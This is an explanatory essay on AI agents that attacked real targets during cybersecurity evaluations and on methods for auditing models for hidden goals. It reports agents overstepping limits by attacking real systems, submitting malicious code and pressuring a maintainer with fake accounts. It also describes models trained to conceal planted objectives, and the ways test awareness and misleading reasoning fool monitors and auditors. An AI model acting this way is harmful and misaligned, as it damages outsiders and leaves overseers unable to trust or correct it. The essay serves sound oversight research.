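Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered the first three incidents. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote.

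Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real after only 1 in 100 of its actions.

Anthropic then reran parts of the first three incidents with changes to what the model saw.

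| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | It said more often that the system might be real, but attacked about as often |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit notice that the system was on the live internet | It abandoned its original route every time, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | It stopped every time, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
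| Internal research model | Permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, soon after its target disappeared | It gave up every time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23% of reruns, mostly only to read |

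Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. The models kept looking for the flag wherever they thought it might be, which fits reckless pursuit of the task better than the Hugging Face attack does. But the models also had to find the flag to pass, so these incidents cannot rule out that they were pursuing the score.

Neither the internal model nor the early version of Opus 4.6 behaved as though it valued the flag for its own sake. The internal model was willing to give up when new instructions promised no penalty for doing so. A model that wanted the flag above all would have kept looking, but one that wanted to avoid a bad score could safely stop, as could one that would rather stop but had thought it had to continue. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault prevented the command from working.

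Another rerun supports the interpretation that the model was acting out of habit. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to interact only with systems named in the task, it stopped immediately 90% of the time. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. The score, task and rule were the same in both cases, so the model's own recent activity seems to have made it more likely to continue.

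Anthropic also looked for the cause in training. Mythos 5 had trained on simulated websites and sometimes excused reckless acts because they weren't real, but this became less common as training went on. Anthropic had also left out some exercises that rewarded the model only for accepting that a task was impossible. It compared Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same starting point on more such alignment exercises. That version scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, while Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Training therefore affects the behaviour, though Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

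In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models took part. A version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to exploit flawed tasks took part in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding such exploits makes this kind of attack more likely. It doesn't show whether the rewards train a model to pursue the score as a goal or teach it habits.

### Knowing about people and caring about them

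AISI's incident, also in July, raises the question of whether knowing the facts would have been enough. Its agents had open internet access and ran with some safety filters off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Cyber Daily reports that an error had left the tasks with no apparent solution. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

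iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's conclusion that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent nevertheless appears to have treated the developers as part of the test. If that was an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack.

AISI replayed the scenario and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model often answered that attacking would be harmful when AISI asked it separately.

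A simple calculation shows why information alone may not help. Suppose that an attack raises the agent's chance of success by $g$, that the agent gives probability $p$ to the target being a real outsider, and that its goal counts harm to an outsider as a loss of $c$. It attacks if

$$g > p\,c$$

With $g = 0.4$ and $c = 1$, the agent attacks when $p$ is 0.1 but not when $p$ is 0.9. With $c = 0.1$, it attacks even when it is certain that the person is real. The replays are consistent with a small $c$, whether the agent was pursuing the score or the task. They don't show which one it was pursuing, but they are evidence against the attack being only a mistake about the facts.

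This inference assumes that the model believed what AISI told it. If it privately still thought the person was fictional, its behaviour would stay the same even if $c$ were large. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate is hard to interpret.

Mythos 5 abandoned its original route every time Anthropic explicitly notified it that the system was real and not part of the exercise. This seems to show more concern for real systems, but an agent pursuing only the flag could also have stopped, because the notice might have made attacking the system look less likely to lead to the flag.

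Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of how an agent can know that something is real without caring about it. Its reasoning described the website and its users as real, but it continued anyway. It responded to a lack of permission, but rarely asked whether it had permission until someone raised the issue.

Many of the Hugging Face agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what others were doing, and none in which an agent did so.

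Retrieving a flag from a particular machine is a goal about the actual world. An agent that wanted the real flag would have no motive to fool the scorer, but it would still have a motive to break into a stranger's system if the flag might be there. Similarly, an agent that wants an apricot on the plate can know that the apricots next door belong to someone. Unless its goal or a separate rule gives weight to the neighbour's interests, those interests are an omitted attribute, like the landowner's woodland, and knowing more about the neighbour only helps the agent plan the theft.

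### How investigators found and read the cases

These incidents came to light because they were alarming, so they can't show how often agents behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as its four. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. The two searches covered different activities, so their rates aren't comparable. The agents in all these tests ran without some of their usual safeguards, and many had tasks they could not complete, which probably made cheating or searching elsewhere more likely.

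The agents' motives are also less certain than their actions. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries the agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests.

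Written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the record is intact. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

Reruns are better evidence because investigators can change one thing at a time, but most of Anthropic's began partway through an attack, when the model's earlier actions were already making it more likely to continue. To test properly whether the misbehaviour was a habit learned in training, investigators would also need access to the training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

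## Tests of which goal a system has learned

As long as tampering is impossible or too risky, an agent that wants an apricot on the plate acts the same as one that wants the button pressed, so a record of good behaviour is consistent with either goal.

### What behaviour leaves open

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour would not determine its goal. They were asking how a machine could infer human preferences, but the proof covers any agent whose competence is unknown. They divide the agent into a reward function $R$, which scores its actions in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into a policy $\pi$. A pair fits the behaviour if

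$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy and any reward function, some planner outputs that policy when given that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

Suppose the button is within reach and the agent still places an apricot every time. At least four pairs fit.

| Planner | Value of placing an apricot | Value of pressing the button | What a perfect planner would do with these values |
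|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 1 | 0 | place an apricot |
| Picks the highest value, but never notices the button | 0.95 | 1 | press the button |
| Picks the lowest value | −1 | 0 | press the button |
| Always places an apricot | 0 | 0 | either |

The last column matters if the system later becomes a better planner, or if a developer gives the inferred goal to a more capable system. Mindermann and Armstrong also draw on an earlier result about acting on a guessed goal. Whatever a second agent did on the first agent's behalf, some goal that fits the first agent's behaviour would make the second agent's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

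Most of these pairs look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But three contrived pairs are hardly more complex than the policy:

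- a planner that always follows the policy, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does
- a planner that minimises immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the policy does

All three are therefore nearly as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both signs in a sensible pair also adds very little length, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

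The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is more complex than the contrived ones. They reason that a realistic account has to specify each human bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

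Extra assumptions about the planner would help. If a tester knows that the planner is perfect, the remaining ambiguity is mild. Some of it, such as whether every value is doubled, makes no important difference, and watching the agent in enough different environments resolves the rest. A weaker assumption is that the agent favours better options but makes random errors, choosing action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta V(a)}$, where $V(a)$ is the action's value and a larger $\beta$ means fewer errors. This rules out the last two rows of the table but gets the second row wrong. An agent that never notices the button makes the same mistake every time, which looks like a strong preference for apricots to a tester who assumes random errors.

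People often agree about what others want. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions of this kind and can't have learned them from observation alone.

The theorem covers only behaviour, but developers can also examine a trained network's internal activity and its training data. A network that compares plans works differently inside from one that has memorised "place an apricot", even if the two always act alike.

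### A goal planted for auditors to find

Researchers can practise finding goals on a model that has deliberately been given one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the goal of pleasing reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal its objective. It also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general aim as well as particular tricks.

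Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the network and its training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders (which break a network's activity down into patterns that people can often interpret), searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal what it knew. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective. One failure is weak evidence that access helps, but later results also suggest that it does.

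Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success again depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

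Searching the training data is especially useful when the data include documents that describe the goal. A goal that emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning would probably leave no such documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried the game without the data. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state $h$ in words, and another to reconstruct the state from that description, $z$. Training minimises the average of

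$$\| h - \hat{h}(z) \|^2$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the reconstruction. A good reconstruction means that the words contain much of the information in the state.

According to the website Noqta (2026), agents that could read these descriptions found the cause of the model's misbehaviour without its training data 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for other methods. The descriptions can include false details. A description of a text about a royal dynasty, for example, might name a king whom the text never mentions.

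### Detection rates in AuditBench

A single planted goal can't show which auditing methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests or writing reward functions that are easy to wirehead. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. For half of them, they used a stronger method that both rewarded concealment and penalised confessions.

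An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and have a second AI model write many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
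| Chat, and have a second AI model set up many cases in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have a second AI model supply many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Having a model write the user's message can reveal what it saw in training. Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in a model so that it gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. When the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. An agent investigating the model then compared how it treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to plant it.

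The type of training made as much difference as the tools. Averaged across all tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. The best method, continuing texts, succeeded about 85% of the time on models trained on documents but about 31% of the time on those trained on conversations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern for a method that compares a model with a reference version. A tool that works on one kind of planted behaviour may therefore fail on another.

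The agent caused some of the failures. In two-thirds of the investigations where the agent could have the model continue texts without help from a second AI model, the agent never did so. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger investigator might do better. Other failures may have occurred because the behaviours were planted too weakly. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a check for whether they clearly showed their planted behaviour.

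These rates mostly measure whether an investigator can name a behaviour. To learn which goal causes that behaviour, a tester can examine the network, ask the model, or create situations in which different goals lead to different actions.

### Making the reward and the world come apart

In the apricot room, a tester could offer the agent either a real apricot that the person won't see or a wax one that will earn a button press. If the agent believed the situation was real and chose the real apricot, this would show that the fruit mattered more to its choice than the button press did in that situation.

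A small calculation shows how much this condition matters. Suppose the tester thinks the agent is equally likely to be an apricot-seeker or a button-seeker. An apricot-seeker always passes. A button-seeker passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability $t$, because it then expects the tester to reward the honest choice. After a pass, the probability that the agent is an apricot-seeker is

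$$\frac{1}{1+t}$$

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have learned the intended goal about the world or the goal of maximising reward. An agent with the intended goal always passes the test, while a reward-maximiser passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability $t$. After one pass, the probability that the agent has the intended goal is $1/(1+t)$, which is 91% if $t$ is 0.1 but only 53% if $t$ is 0.9. When $t$ is 0.9, ten passes would raise the probability to 74% if the agent had to recognise each test separately. If the same clue revealed all the tests, ten passes would provide no more evidence than one.

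Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised tests of this kind. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. This is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader through training documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In early trials, before they set two parties against each other, they could not identify the model's goal. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too.

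Even with the final method, a model that passes by not following the grader may still be a reward-seeker, because the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will keep working on models that can tell when someone has altered their beliefs.

Evidence about how much test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an Anthropic model that almost never misbehaved in tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

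Both results could hold, because a model may represent that it is being tested without mentioning it in its answers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each, a probe at the best layer distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which answers did. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the others from real chats, so the probe may partly have detected differences in style.

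Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model's output too often included statements that it was being tested.

The design of a test can also change the result when awareness isn't the problem. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had one AI model, the auditor, invent scenarios to test another, while a panel of other models scored reward hacking from 1 to 10. In one case, giving the auditor transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark alone had much of the same effect. In another case, giving the auditor real code to make the scenarios more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor did not find the right situation.

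### Reading the network

A tester could distinguish goals that lead to the same action by changing the agent's internal representations and seeing whether its choice changes. If changing the representation of the apricot altered the choice and changing the representation of the button did not, this would be direct evidence that the agent was pursuing the apricot. Finding a representation of the apricot in the network is not enough, since an agent pursuing the button also needs to know where the apricot is.

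Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When researchers reduced the influence of the model's representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The experiment shows that information about the grader can affect what a model does, but not why the model uses it.

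A pass is harder to interpret, because failing to find a representation of the button doesn't show that none exists. An apparent representation of the apricot could instead be a representation of the camera picture. Internal tools have also had limited success against concealment. In AuditBench, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model. On models with the stronger training against confessing, agents with the tools did nearly 4 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat.

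Test awareness weakens internal tests too. A button-seeker that recognises a test may really plan to place the apricot, and a tester who read that plan correctly would still misjudge what the agent would do elsewhere. But internal readings can help detect test awareness. Noqta reports that the descriptions developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revealed unspoken test awareness in about 16% of destructive coding tasks and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. These figures cannot be checked against an independent record of the model's beliefs, but making test prompts more realistic lowered the measured awareness, as one would expect if the method works.

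### Asking the model

A model's claim that it wants an apricot on the plate is weak evidence that it does, because a button-seeker that expected someone to grade its answer would say the same. A direct question about goals also makes it obvious that someone is checking. A confession is more informative than a denial, but it can be false. In AuditBench, models pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigating agent to follow false leads.

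Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. This made the models more likely to reveal hidden objectives under questioning, even when their prompts pressed them to conceal those objectives.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a small add-on that made each version describe its own behaviour. They then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on. An agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. The next-best method in their comparison reached 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for a method that has the model continue texts, so the lead may be small.

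The add-on also produces false reports. It described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers on two models that did this in tests, and in 15.8% of its answers on comparable models that did not.

The add-on's most revealing failure was on a copy of the model that tried to get high scores from reward models. With the add-on, the copy reported 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported this goal. An auditor could have listed many of the biases and still missed the goal that connected them.

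If a model with the add-on reports no hidden behaviour, that is stronger evidence than an ordinary denial, because the add-on changes the model itself and so makes the answer depend less on the model's honesty. But in these experiments, researchers instilled the hidden behaviours and trained the models not to admit them. No one has shown that the method works on a model that developed its own goal and reasons for hiding it.

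### From planted goals to real ones

Detection rates for planted behaviours give a rough idea of how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose that 20% of systems have a harmful goal, and that an audit finds it 59% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 20% to about 9%. At the 22.2% detection rate for AuditBench's most difficult models, the probability falls only to about 16%.

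Real audits may do worse than this. In AuditBench, an agent succeeded if one of its ten guesses matched an answer the researchers already knew. With an ordinary system, nobody could tell which guess, if any, was right. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find in the network than behaviour that emerges from ordinary training.

Shenoy and colleagues tested part of this difference. They planted a behaviour in the original model before making the versions used to train the add-on, so every version had it. The add-on reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of its answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the original model lacked it. A goal from a system's main training would be like the behaviour that every version shared, since there might be no earlier version without the goal to compare against.

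An audit that finds nothing harmful also doesn't show that the agent has the intended goal. The agent that wants round orange things on plates has no alarming trait for an auditor to find. To certify the apricot agent, a tester would have to rule out every alternative goal that could matter later, without a list of them.

The tester would also need to know what the agent would do if it could tamper and nobody could stop it. A simulation of that situation is informative only if the agent believes it is real. Creating the real situation would mean giving up control of the agent before knowing the result.
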